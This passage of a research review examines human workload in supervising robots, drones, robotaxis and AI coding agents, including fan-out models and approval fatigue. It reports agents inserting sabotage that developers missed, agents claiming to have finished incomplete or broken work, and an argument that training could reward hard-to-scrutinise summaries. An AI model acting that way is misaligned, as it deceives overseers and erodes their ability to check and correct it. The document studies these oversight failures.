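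In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) used a driving simulation to examine an older method that requests help when several networks disagree about what to do. The method both missed necessary requests and made unnecessary ones. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the expert thought an intervention was necessary, but the networks agreed with one another, so the method didn't request help. On a later curve, the agent was driving well, but the networks disagreed, so the method requested help. Disagreement between the networks indicates that a situation is unfamiliar, but an agent can also be confidently wrong in a familiar situation.

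Their alternative, AIM, learns to predict when the expert would step in. It compares the agent's actions with the expert's and requests help where it expects them to differ. With expert involvement limited to 2,000 steps for each method, the agent trained with AIM succeeded in 82% of drives and the one trained with ThriftyDAgger in 58%. The expert supplied 24% of AIM's training steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's, so AIM didn't request less help overall, but it seems to have requested it at more useful moments. All the experts were trained neural networks, so the experiment can't show whether AIM reduces a person's workload.

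Needless requests for help are hard to avoid because failures are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 moments lead to failure, and the software detects 9 of those 10 but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990. It makes about 59 requests, of which about 50 are needless, and misses one failure. If the robot improves until only one moment in 1,000 leads to failure, the software still makes about 50 requests, nearly all needless. A threshold that suits a robot that fails often can therefore waste the supervisor's time once the robot improves.

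How cautious the software should be depends on what a failure costs. In principle, it should call when

probability of failure × cost of failure > cost of a call

If a call takes 30 seconds of the operator's time and a dropped rock takes a minute to pick up, the robot should call when it is more likely than not to fail. If the drop would lose a sample worth an hour's work, the robot should call once the chance of failure reaches 0.8%. This rule only works if the software estimates that chance accurately. If the true chance of failure is 50% and the software's estimate is 0.1%, the robot won't call in either case.

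When an agent decides when to ask for help, the requests it fails to make are harder to discover than the needless ones. Supervisors notice needless requests and can ask for a higher threshold, but a missed request produces no signal, and a supervisor who is busy with something else won't see the failure. Researchers have to find these cases by checking outcomes.

Newer methods try to reduce both errors. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learned from past interventions which calls for help were likely to be useful. The software reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices better without making experts perform worse. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate how far the task has progressed, and calls a human based on those estimates. Such a monitor may be less likely than a measure of the robot's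 own uncertainty to miss errors the robot doesn't recognize, but it could still count a wrong action as progress.

For one agent whose failures are serious and easy to see, letting the human decide when to step in (human-gating) is probably safer over short periods, though watching takes effort. Letting the agents request help (agent-gating) makes more sense when there are several, since people watching three robots achieved fewer successes than people whom ThriftyDAgger called when needed. The two can be combined, as in *UniIntervene++* (2026), where software makes many of the corrections and a human can override it. If the software fails to request help when it should, the override protects against the mistake only if the human is watching.

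## One operator and many agents

The researchers chose to have each person supervise three robots in the ThriftyDAgger experiment. How many robots one person can supervise depends on how often the robots need help and how long it takes to give it. Assigning several robots to each person could greatly reduce the number of operators needed. Hooey and colleagues noted in 2017 that a single unmanned vehicle, such as the Predator military drone, typically needed several operators.

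### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Neglect time* (NT) is how long an agent works acceptably without human attention. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the human then needs to bring the agent back to acceptable work. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe how to measure *fan-out* (FO), the number of robots that one person can operate at once.

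Suppose a delivery drone flies properly for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's time. While it flies, the operator can help three other drones for 30 seconds each, and return to the first just as it needs help again. The operator can therefore handle four drones:

FO = NT / IT + 1 = 90 / 30 + 1 = 4

The fraction is the number of other drones, and the 1 is the first drone. Halving the interaction time to 15 seconds or doubling the neglect time to 180 seconds would raise fan-out to 7. A company that can't make its drones more capable might get the same benefit by improving the operator's screen.

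### Time spent waiting

This calculation assumes that the operator reaches each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds, fan-out falls to 90/45 + 1 = 3.

A drone may wait because the operator is still helping another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. After noticing, the operator still has to rebuild situation awareness by working out where the drone is and what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell count this last delay as interaction time, because they couldn't tell from mouse clicks when people had finished rebuilding awareness and begun to solve the problem. Scholtz treats it as a separate quantity in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, which assesses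 whether one person could control several semi-autonomous vehicles.

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones that attacked targets on a schedule, and replanned when threats or targets changed. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Working faster would shorten the first delay, but only better alarms or closer attention would shorten the second. Drones that alert the operator themselves (agent-gating) could remove most of the second delay, provided they detect the problem.

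The 264-second figure may be too high. The researchers recorded a failure to notice whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so someone who sat still to think would count as inattentive.

Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% even when the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed help.

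Only three people used each version, and everyone had four drones, so the experiment can't show whether the predicted limits were right. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

### Why requests pile up

With three of the 90-second drones and no waiting, the operator works for 90 seconds in every 120, or 75% of the time. Researchers call this share *utilisation*. If every drone also waits 15 seconds, each cycle takes 135 seconds and utilisation falls to 67%, because the wait delays each drone's next problem.

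Having time to spare doesn't prevent waits, because drones don't take turns. Two may need help in the same second, and then none for a minute. The table comes from a standard queueing model, in which the flying and helping times vary randomly around averages of 90 and 30 seconds:

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Drones flying properly, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 s | 0.8 |
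| 2 | 47% | 8 s | 1.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 18 s | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 31 s | 2.4 |
| 5 | 89% | 49 s | 2.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 70 s | 2.8 |

With three drones, chance alone produces an average wait of 18 seconds, close to the 15 seconds in the example. The simple formula allows a fourth drone, but adding it keeps only 0.4 more drones working on average and nearly doubles the average wait. The operator can't keep more than three drones flying properly on average, however many there are, because each flies for 90 seconds and the operator can send off at most one every 30 seconds.

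There is no exact number of drones at which an operator stops coping. Six might be acceptable if they can wait safely by hovering over a field, and three might be too many if a waiting drone is about to hit something. The waiting time also depends on the number of drones, so a company can't measure it with three and use the same figure in the formula for ten.

Real requests can cluster more than they would at random, because one event may affect several agents. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, analysed a NASA experiment in which pilots each supervised 12 simulated drones delivering food in San Diego. Twice in each 15-minute trial, a temporary no-fly zone blocked the routes of either two or four drones. If a pilot rerouted the drones one at a time and took 30 seconds for each (an invented figure), two blocked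 drones would wait an average of 15 seconds for the pilot's attention, and four would wait an average of 45.

Chandarana and colleagues used data from 10 of the 12 pilots to predict whether workload ratings would fall above or below the median. Their predictions were right 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for temporal demand and 64% for frustration, where guessing would give about 50%. The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict all four ratings. They think this is because that time includes reorienting attention, which suggests that reorienting adds noticeably to workload.

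These accuracies are probably optimistic. The researchers tried every combination of predictors and kept the best, and their random splits could put one pilot's data in both the training and test sets. Because of the pandemic, the pilots spoke their commands to a researcher who worked the controls, so two people shared the workload. The results offer clues about what makes managing 12 drones demanding, but they don't show that one pilot can do it safely.

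### How busy is too busy

Cummings and Mitchell warn that performance gets significantly worse once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, trace this often-quoted limit mainly to two studies. In 1978, Schmidt found in a queueing model of air traffic control that delays grew rapidly as the share of time controllers were busy rose from 65 to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70%. A later experiment on controlling several drones found a similar effect.

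Schmidt's result is partly arithmetic, because any queue of random requests grows faster as the operator gets busier. In the table above, the third drone adds 10 seconds to the average wait, the fourth adds 13 and the fifth adds 18, with no threshold at 70%.

Lee and colleagues didn't find a threshold either. They had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds between longer periods of work. They measured utilisation as the share of time worked since the start of the last break. Errors rose linearly with utilisation, from about 30% of decisions at 50% utilisation to 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. But utilisation climbed to 90% by the end of every work period. Nobody worked a whole session at 50% or 70%, so a threshold could still exist for sustained work.

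The 70% limit is a reasonable planning allowance. An operator who is busy 70% of the time on average will sometimes have three requests at once, and needs the other 30% to deal with them, look around and rest. But utilisation measures only time, not workload, which is the share of mental capacity in use. Thirty seconds of approving an obvious detour counts the same as 30 seconds of preventing a collision. An operator anxiously watching six screens may count as idle if researchers record only clicks.

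### When agents and operators affect each other

The fan-out formula assumes that agents are identical and don't affect one another. In a shared air corridor, moving one drone out of a no-fly zone may put it in another drone's path, so one 30-second correction can create a second request.

Interaction time may also grow with the number of agents, because the operator has more to keep track of. Suppose each drone after the first adds five seconds to every interaction. With four drones, each interaction takes 45 seconds, and the formula gives a fan-out of 3, one fewer than the operator has, even without counting any time the drones spend waiting.

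Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the human thinks it can. An operator who trusts the 90-second drone for only 45 seconds will check it too often, which lowers fan-out to 45/30 + 1 = 2.5. An operator who trusts it for 150 seconds will leave it in trouble for a minute. In the paper's experiment, the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people could handle. According to the new model, this overestimate grows as people's beliefs about the robots get further from what the robots can do.

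This makes trust a practical limit on staffing. A company could double its drones' neglect time and gain nothing until its operators believed it.

### What a second, fourth or sixth agent costs

Supervising more agents usually means more work, so it's hard to tell whether the extra load comes from the added work or from divided attention. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) kept the amount of work constant in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*. In their experiment at Tsinghua University, 12 undergraduates checked the advice of an assistant that assigned unmanned vehicles, and monitored a system that kept ships on course. In every condition they did eight tasks of each kind, either with one agent at a time or with two at once.

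NASA-TLX workload scores averaged 39.8 with one agent at a time and 48.3 with two. Based on the published test result, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 11 points, so the effect is clear despite the small sample. Some of the increase may come from time pressure, since operators working with two agents at once could have done the same tasks in less time, but the paper gives no completion times to check this.

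Mixing the two kinds of agent added another 2.7 points, perhaps because people had to keep two sets of rules in mind. Situation awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6 when people had two agents at once. Part of that fall probably repeats the workload result, as it did in the experiment on monitoring a car and a drone.

In a second experiment with 22 people, Xu and colleagues had the agents display their reasoning as well as their conclusions. Workload fell from about 42 to 36, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%. The extra information saved operators some work, such as calculating scores for the recommended vehicles, which probably explains why it helped more than explanations did in the convoy experiments.

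Advice from software can also improve an operator's results without making the job feel easier. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* tested software that suggested up to three next actions to people searching for missing persons with six simulated drones. When a drone's image software detected a possible person with confidence above a set threshold, the drone stopped searching until the operator checked the picture, so any delay in checking reduced search time. Operators could raise the confidence thresholds to reduce the number of checks, but rarely did so without advice.

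| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| Changes to search settings | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| Drones people thought they could manage | 7.54 | 6.83 |

With advice, people found 20% more targets and searched 26% more of the area, but their workload didn't change significantly. They may have used the help to do more rather than to work less.

The figures of 7.54 and 6.83 drones are opinions, since nobody tried more than six. The statistical tests were also one-sided, for improvement only. With two-sided tests, p would be about 0.08 for both the extra targets and the extra drones, but the larger search area and the extra changes to search settings would clearly remain significant.

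Giving drones more authority reduces workload but lets more of their mistakes through. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 41 people supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers. Workload was significantly lower when the drones labelled each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral than when people chose the labels themselves, with or without advice. People also identified more targets correctly, probably because the drones' labels were right about 92% of the time.

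But people corrected fewer of the wrong labels as the drones' authority increased, and fewest when the drones didn't wait for approval. Although each five-minute mission contained only two wrong labels, the result is worrying for anyone who plans to raise fan-out by giving agents more authority, because an operator with more agents has less time to look for their mistakes.

### Commanding a swarm

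So far, we have assumed that the operator deals with each agent separately. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation on the same new model of fan-out, criticises older models for being limited to one-to-one interaction. If an operator can send 25 drones to search a street with one command, the 25 count as roughly one agent in the formula. Commanding four such groups would take about as much work as commanding four individual drones.

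The US defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of command in its OFFSET programme, in which one person commanded more than a hundred air and ground vehicles in field trials. The commander wore body sensors, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate workload during the mission. This method doesn't interrupt the commander, but factors other than workload also affect body signals.

Group commands don't help with failures that affect one vehicle at a time. Suppose each drone in a swarm of 100 needs individual help once every 50 minutes, for 30 seconds. The operator would then have to help two drones a minute, which would leave no time to command the swarm. One person can therefore run a large swarm only if losing some drones is acceptable, or if somebody else looks after the ones that fail.

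### Answering a robotaxi and driving one

Robotaxi companies have far fewer remote staff than vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one person for about 43 vehicles, although some of the fleet will be parked or charging at any moment.

Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours a week, so the average ride can use at most about 1 minute 46 seconds of an assistant's time. If the assistants are busy 70% of the time, the average ride uses about 74 seconds.

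Such a ratio is possible because the assistants mostly answer questions. Waymo says they give advice and don't steer or drive (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Only a separate US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. The truck company Aurora doesn't allow remote driving at all. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). A long wait then delays the truck but shouldn't cause a crash.

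Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A remote driver controls the vehicle directly, with the full response load, and sees the road with a delay. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No research or federal standard gives a similar limit for remote advice.

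Even occasional remote driving can increase the number of operators a company needs. Suppose answering a vehicle's request takes 30 seconds and driving the vehicle remotely takes ten minutes. If one request in 20 needs driving, the average interaction time nearly doubles, to 58.5 seconds, and other vehicles may wait up to ten minutes for that operator.

Answering can be hard, however. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that a Waymo vehicle sent a remote assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The vehicle used incorrect information from the assistant and passed a bus that had its stop sign out, according to the federal investigation that Markey's office cites. In such a case, the assistant has to understand an unfamiliar street from camera images while traffic is moving. The assistant may spend most of the interaction building situation awareness and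 very little of it giving the answer.

Each person handles far fewer vehicles when they have to watch them continuously. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles and passed any that needed help to a separate operator. Coventry University, where the researchers work, concluded that five vehicles per person was efficient without being overwhelming. Human Progress (2026), a secondary source, reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant can be higher because its assistants don't have to notice problems for themselves.

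Outsiders can't check whether 43 is too many, because they don't know how often the vehicles ask for help. Markey's office asked seven companies for that figure, and all refused to give it. It also asked for their policies on the number of vehicles per assistant. Aurora gave no ratio in its reply but said that its assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) found no US federal standards for remote assistance. When it published its report, it announced a bill to set standards for where assistants work, how long signals may take, what qualifications assistants need and what companies must report. The announced standards don't include a limit on how many vehicles one person may assist. US rules for small drones, by contrast, have long limited a pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver.

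## Supervising AI agents in software and office work

People who supervise AI agents in software and office work mostly read the code, spreadsheets and reports the agents produce and decide whether they are right. Mistakes are much harder to see than in robotics. A supervisor can easily see a gripper heading for the wrong cup, but a faulty program can look just like a correct one and run normally for a month before it charges a customer twice.

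Checking can also take as long as doing the work. To confirm that a report cites its sources correctly, someone has to read the sources. The main compensation is that the checking can usually wait. A draft that sits unread overnight does no harm, whereas a driver taking over from an automated car may have only seconds to act.

Some supervision has to happen while the agent is working, though. An agent writing code also runs commands, and some of these delete files or send data elsewhere without leaving any trace in the finished code. Agents often ask permission first, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if the human approves. The supervisor can therefore review finished work at a convenient time, but has to approve actions while the agent waits.

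### The cost of checking

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites estimates that a coding agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40. At the middle of both ranges, ten minutes of the agent's output takes nearly an hour to read. The paper also cites a study of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even with an explicit warning on the screen, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for missing the sabotage was barely reviewing the code.

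Developers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may well not apply to current agents. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution with surveys that ask developers how much work their agents save.

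### Less work, but harder work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who were using coding agents. Of these, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72% agreed that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of the sample (101 people) reported both a reduction and at least five demanding activities.

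These activities most often got one of the top two ratings:

- understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%);
- tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%);
- dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

All three involve working out what an agent has done. The agents' own reports aren't always reliable, since 41% of developers often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. And 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code.

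Using an agent can reduce the total effort a task takes while making the work more intense. In an invented example, a feature takes a developer four hours to write by hand, at 50% of capacity. With an agent, the developer spends half an hour giving instructions at 50% and an hour reviewing the result at 85%. Total effort, measured as hours multiplied by share of capacity, falls from 2.0 to 1.1, but the hour of review is much more demanding than any hour of writing. If the developer fills the day with features built this way, the average load rises from 50% to 73%. One of the survey's respondents said that moving from writing to reviewing "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

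The question of whether agents have reduced their workload also requires developers to compare working with and without agents, but they can rate an activity such as code review on its own. They could therefore find reviewing an agent's code extremely demanding and still find it easier than writing the code themselves.

Even if the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 52% of developers (83% of 63%) to give both. The published figures imply that about 79% of developers who found at least five activities very demanding reported a lighter workload, compared with roughly 90% of the rest. Demanding supervision seems to offset the reduction in workload for some developers, but not for most.

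The sample excludes anyone who tried agents and gave them up, so the 83% figure probably makes agents look better than they are. Wu and colleagues wrote their own questions instead of using an established scale, and they discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished suspiciously fast. No one in the survey worked without AI for comparison, so the reduction in workload is the developers' own estimate.

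### Does delegating more lower the load?

Two experiments compared a coding assistant, which makes suggestions for a person to apply, with an agent that edits and runs the code itself, and they found opposite results.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with an agent called OpenHands. In spring 2025, 20 students used each for 40 minutes, in random order. The students regularly used Copilot but had never used an agent. They completed 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Most agreed that the agent imposed less cognitive load (an average of 3.95 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement). But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, and only a minority preferred the agent's.

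The experiment also suggests that the agent halved people's effort, from 25.1 minutes to 12.5, but the two figures were measured differently. The Copilot figure covers the whole task, while the agent figure covers only the time when the agent was waiting for instructions. It therefore leaves out any time students spent watching the agent work, as did the formula for the burden of interventions. When Chen and colleagues included the agent's working time, its average rose to 27.9 minutes. The averages also cover only people who got the task right, which the percentages suggest was five people with Copilot and 12 with the agent.

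Schutz and colleagues measured workload with EEG instead of asking participants about it. Between May and September 2026, 11 students each did two 20-minute sessions, one with Copilot's chat assistant and one with an agent called Cursor. They worked on their own project in one session and an unfamiliar program in the other. The researchers calculated load as the ratio of theta power at the front of the head to alpha power further back, compared with the same ratio at rest, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no change.

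The headline result is that load was higher with the agent on both kinds of project. But nobody used both tools on the same project, so it helps to arrange the medians by group:

| Group | With the chat assistant | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Used the agent on their own project | 0.25 (unfamiliar code) | 0.94 (own project) |
| Used the agent on unfamiliar code | 0.67 (own project) | 0.49 (unfamiliar code) |

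Load rose by 0.69 with the agent in the first group and fell by 0.18 in the second. If the effects of the tool and the project add up, the agent raised load by about 0.26 and working on one's own project raised it by about 0.44, so code ownership seems to have mattered more than the choice of tool. The headset also failed in two sessions, so the 0.94 figure comes from only three people. One unusual student could account for much of the result, and Schutz and colleagues sensibly describe the EEG readings without testing them statistically.

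Schutz and colleagues have stronger evidence on how students checked the work. Between prompts, students read the code 62 to 73% of the time with the chat assistant, but 29 to 34% of the time with the agent. With the agent, they mostly ran the program and looked at what it did. Load differed most between the tools while students were writing prompts and looking at the running program. The researchers think that checking a program by running it takes effort because the person has to reconstruct what the agent changed. That is plausible, but this kind of check can also miss anything the screen doesn't display, such as a password stored where anyone can read it.

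The results of the two experiments may be compatible. In the 2025 experiment, people compared whole tasks, while the EEG measured how intense the work was from moment to moment in sessions of fixed length. An agent that made each minute harder but halved the time taken would look better in the 2025 comparison and worse on the EEG. Neither experiment included a condition without AI, so neither can show whether supervising an agent is less work than programming by hand.

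### Several agents at once

Many developers start a second agent while the first one works. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who often did this. On average, they spent 45% of their coding time with several AI sessions running, 49% with one, and 6% without AI. Three sessions at once was the most common arrangement. They usually started another agent because they were waiting for one to finish. One person who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

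All 14 said this caused problems. They forgot what they had asked an agent to do, or came back to a window and found the agent had been waiting for an answer. Multiple resource theory predicts trouble here, because reading one agent's output and writing instructions for another both need language and focal vision.

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to reduce this burden. The tool identifies jobs that would interfere with each other, keeps a log of each session and displays all the agents on one screen, with a signal when one needs attention. In the experiment, 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs, once with ParallelPilot and once with ordinary tools, in counterbalanced order.

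| | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching sessions, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Feeling of control, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

With the tool, tracking agents got easier even though people had more of them to track. Control didn't improve significantly, and neither did people's success in redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. A signal that an agent has stopped saves the supervisor from having to check, but the supervisor still has to understand the code before correcting it.

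Long and colleagues also told people not to worry about reviewing or merging the code, so the experiment left out the activity that most developers in the survey found demanding. In real work, a developer who finishes 5.69 jobs instead of 4.19 has more code to read. Because the experiment had no condition without AI, it shows that a better display can make supervision lighter, but not whether supervising three agents is lighter than doing the work.

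### The "brain fry" survey

Similar complaints come from other kinds of office work. Researchers at Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers in January 2026. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it.

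According to Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry*, a summary of the article, people whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people whose tools needed little. Bedard and colleagues found no such link between mental fatigue and using AI to replace routine tasks, so oversight seems to be the tiring part.

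The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show that oversight "caused" the extra effort, although Big Medium writes that it did. People with difficult jobs may get AI tools that need more watching, and would have been tired anyway. Someone who is already exhausted may also rate the same amount of oversight as heavier. The question about brain fry also names AI as the cause, so a worker who was tired for several reasons had to decide whether to attribute the tiredness to AI. As with the NASA-TLX, a 14% higher rating doesn't mean 14% more workload.

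The survey also asked workers how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that AI had raised their productivity. *Brain Fry*, published by the jobs website Isarta, reports that agreement averaged 3.3 with one tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. Different people used different numbers of tools, so this doesn't show that any of them would have done better by dropping one. BCG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI, which is another reason to want independent replication.

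The developer survey offers some support. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other tasks were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (a correlation of 0.34). But the survey also relied on self-report, and it measured satisfaction instead of fatigue, so it falls well short of a replication.

### How approval becomes a habit

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to what one is approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, two companies that make AI agents, call it a core vulnerability. It develops roughly like this:

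1. The agent asks permission before each action that might be risky.
2. Nearly every request is harmless, so "approve" is nearly always the right answer.
3. The supervisor learns that reading a request hardly ever changes the answer, and begins to approve from habit.
4. A dangerous request arrives in the same form as the harmless ones, and the supervisor approves it too.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds (invented figures again), the supervisor has to read for nearly three hours to catch one dangerous request. That is worthwhile if the request would have wiped a customer database. But day to day, the supervisor reads hundreds of harmless requests while the agent sits idle.

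*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation, arguing that people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the skill to judge it, and then approve even more readily. The last step of the argument is specific to AI. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are harder to scrutinise.

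The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the argument. Habitual approval is well documented. The loss of skill is likely, but much of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of automation or from studies of students writing essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and give no measurement of it. They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, replying that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often as part of a long plan.

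This reply may overlook how people are adapting. Wu and colleagues cite usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking but also interrupted it more often. In the terms used for robots, they moved from agent-gated towards human-gated intervention. This could be a sensible use of attention if they are actually watching the agent.

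### How often people approve without checking

In the developer survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely to approve at least one type this way (61%, compared with 67% of the others). Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). Skipping close review can be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless, so a habit of skipping it isn't necessarily a mistake.

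Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in actual use, people approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people approve without checking, since most requests deserve approval. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage when they get one substantial decision instead of a stream of small ones, although plans probably also contain more to disagree with.

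Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why 83% of people approved a dangerous command near the start. Perhaps they had already formed the habit of approving commands at work, or didn't read them because nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment. By contrast, in the online game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players judged an agent's requests and missed about a third of the threats across 40,000 plays. A game on a company's blog is weak evidence, and its threats may have been easier to spot. Still, people who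 are looking for threats seem to catch many more of them than people who are trying to complete a task.

Anthropic wanted to justify replacing most approval requests with *auto mode*, in which software checks each action and blocks the risky ones. On the same commands, auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison points out that 11% would still get through. Humans refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic had a product to promote, and real users might be more careful with their own files than paid testers were. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch fewer than half.

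### Do better agents mean less supervision?

The argument that people will have less to check because agents are improving quickly is fairly convincing for approvals. If software catches most dangerous actions and tired humans catch few, removing routine requests reduces safety only slightly and avoids many interruptions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

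It works less well for reviewing finished work. Reading 1,000 lines of code takes about as long whether they contain ten mistakes or one. A better agent therefore reduces repair time, but it reduces reading time only if the supervisor reads less. Reading less is safe if something else, such as thorough automated tests, catches the remaining mistakes. In the developer survey, 38% said they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing an agent's code.

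People also seem to respond to easier supervision by taking on more work. With ParallelPilot, developers ran about one more agent at their peak and thought they could comfortably supervise 4.0 agents in future, compared with 2.6 without it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who stopped approving individual actions and now usually has three or four sessions open. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though keener users may have been more likely to turn it on.

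As with fan-out, running more agents can cancel out the checking time saved on each. Suppose a developer runs two agents and each needs 20 minutes of checking an hour, or 40 minutes in total. If better agents need only ten minutes each, the developer can keep two and halve the checking, or run four and get twice as much done. Running four still takes 40 minutes of checking an hour, and the developer has four projects to keep in mind instead of two. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can scrutinise, and warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything fails.

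None of these studies followed the same people as their agents improved, so we don't know how much of the saving they would keep. Better agents make it possible to supervise with less effort, but developers may not be free to choose to do so. Half of the developers in the survey said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly that they did this also felt somewhat more pressure to keep up with other people's output.

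## Designing the team

Operators rarely decide how much supervising they do. Someone else chooses which steps the agent performs, when control passes between the agent and the operator, how many people supervise the agents and how long a shift lasts. Experiments have tested some of these choices, and each has a drawback.

### Dividing a task by stage

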